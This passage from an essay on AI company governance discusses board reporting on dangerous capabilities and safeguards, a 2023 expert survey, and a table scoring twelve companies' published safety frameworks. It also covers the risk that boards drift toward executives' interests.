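- the tools and networks it can reach
- the date and result of its latest dangerous-capability test
- the date when someone last confirmed that the monitoring worked
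- any safeguard that staff have switched off, and who approved it

This scheduled report is an illustration, and no developer is known to produce one. Because it would be scheduled, it wouldn't depend on somebody deciding that a model is dangerous enough to mention. A director who saw that staff had switched off a safeguard in May without approval would know to ask about it in June. Its weakness is that research staff would supply most of the entries, so the auditors would have to check a few of them against the logs each month.

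Gomez and colleagues would also require extra audits after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in ability or the crossing of a threshold. If a model is used only inside the company, such a gain may be the only warning, because there are no customers to report problems.

### What experts endorsed in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society groups, of whom 51 replied. It asked how far they agreed with 50 statements about practices developers should follow, including internal audit. On average the respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should commission outside audits of their models and test them for dangerous capabilities.

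The result shows that people who worked on the subject, including some at the labs, did not consider these ideas eccentric even in 2023, but it doesn't show which ones work. Respondents could endorse 50 practices without having to choose between, say, an audit unit and ten more safety researchers. The authors also chose whom to ask, and 41 of those people didn't answer.

### What companies have put in writing

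Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in 12 companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, and others reviewed the scores for consistency.

The total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are the scores for governance as a whole and for the four criteria closest to a board's sources of information:

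| Company | Governance overall | Reporting risk to senior managers and the board | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
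| Naver | 18% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggested that this gap reflects a failure to adopt known practices, because banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and auditors. That seems right for governance, where improvement doesn't depend on a scientific discovery.

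A company could score well in the reporting column without promising to tell a director anything. OpenAI earned its 75% for reports to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff. Amazon earned 50% for sending alarming test results to a senior vice president, the security chief and lawyers. Of the four highest scorers, only Anthropic earned its score for a passage that named the board. That score is out of date because it is based on the May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

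A company's published framework is also weak evidence of what the company does. Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, but Meta and Amazon scored 0% because their AI frameworks gave those auditors no role. Anthropic's 25% score doesn't reflect its board's safety and risk committee. Other companies may do less than their scores or promises suggest. After promising to share test results, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation. OpenAI tied for the best score on board committees, but its public account of the 2026 incidents doesn't show that anyone warned the committee before July.

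The scores also depend on judgment. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that their organization, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. They published their reasoning for each score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

What the scores do show is which promises somebody could hold a company to, including under California's law on published frameworks.

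### When the board itself drifts

All these proposals assume that directors who know about a danger will act on it. But directors may come to think like the executives, because they approve budgets that only revenue from new models can cover, they may own shares, and they keep hearing that a competitor is ahead.

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for one way this can happen at a listed company. Suppose a company gives up some profit to be safer. A bidder who plans to drop the safeguards can afford to offer more for the shares. Small shareholders each know that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell, even if most of them would prefer the company to keep the safeguards.

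Anthropic's founders have enough votes to make a hostile takeover unlikely, so pressure on the company would come from competition and the need for capital. The board had to approve the 2026 rewrite that removed the unconditional promise to pause. Its approval doesn't show whether the board had drifted, because Anthropic had serious reasons for the change and a board that had drifted would also have approved it.

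Internal audit does little when directors don't want bad news, because the board approves the audit plan. The directors can have the auditors spend the year on office security rather than AI safety. Sending the auditors' plan and reports to people with no financial stake in the company, such as Anthropic's trustees, would make this harder to hide. If the trustees understood what the auditors had been told to ignore, they could replace the directors.

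Audit reports also give directors a selfish reason to act, because stockholders could use them in a Delaware oversight claim. If the auditors tell the board in March that the company's tests are unreliable, and the board approves a release in April without asking for better tests, the board's own records will show that it approved the release despite the warning.
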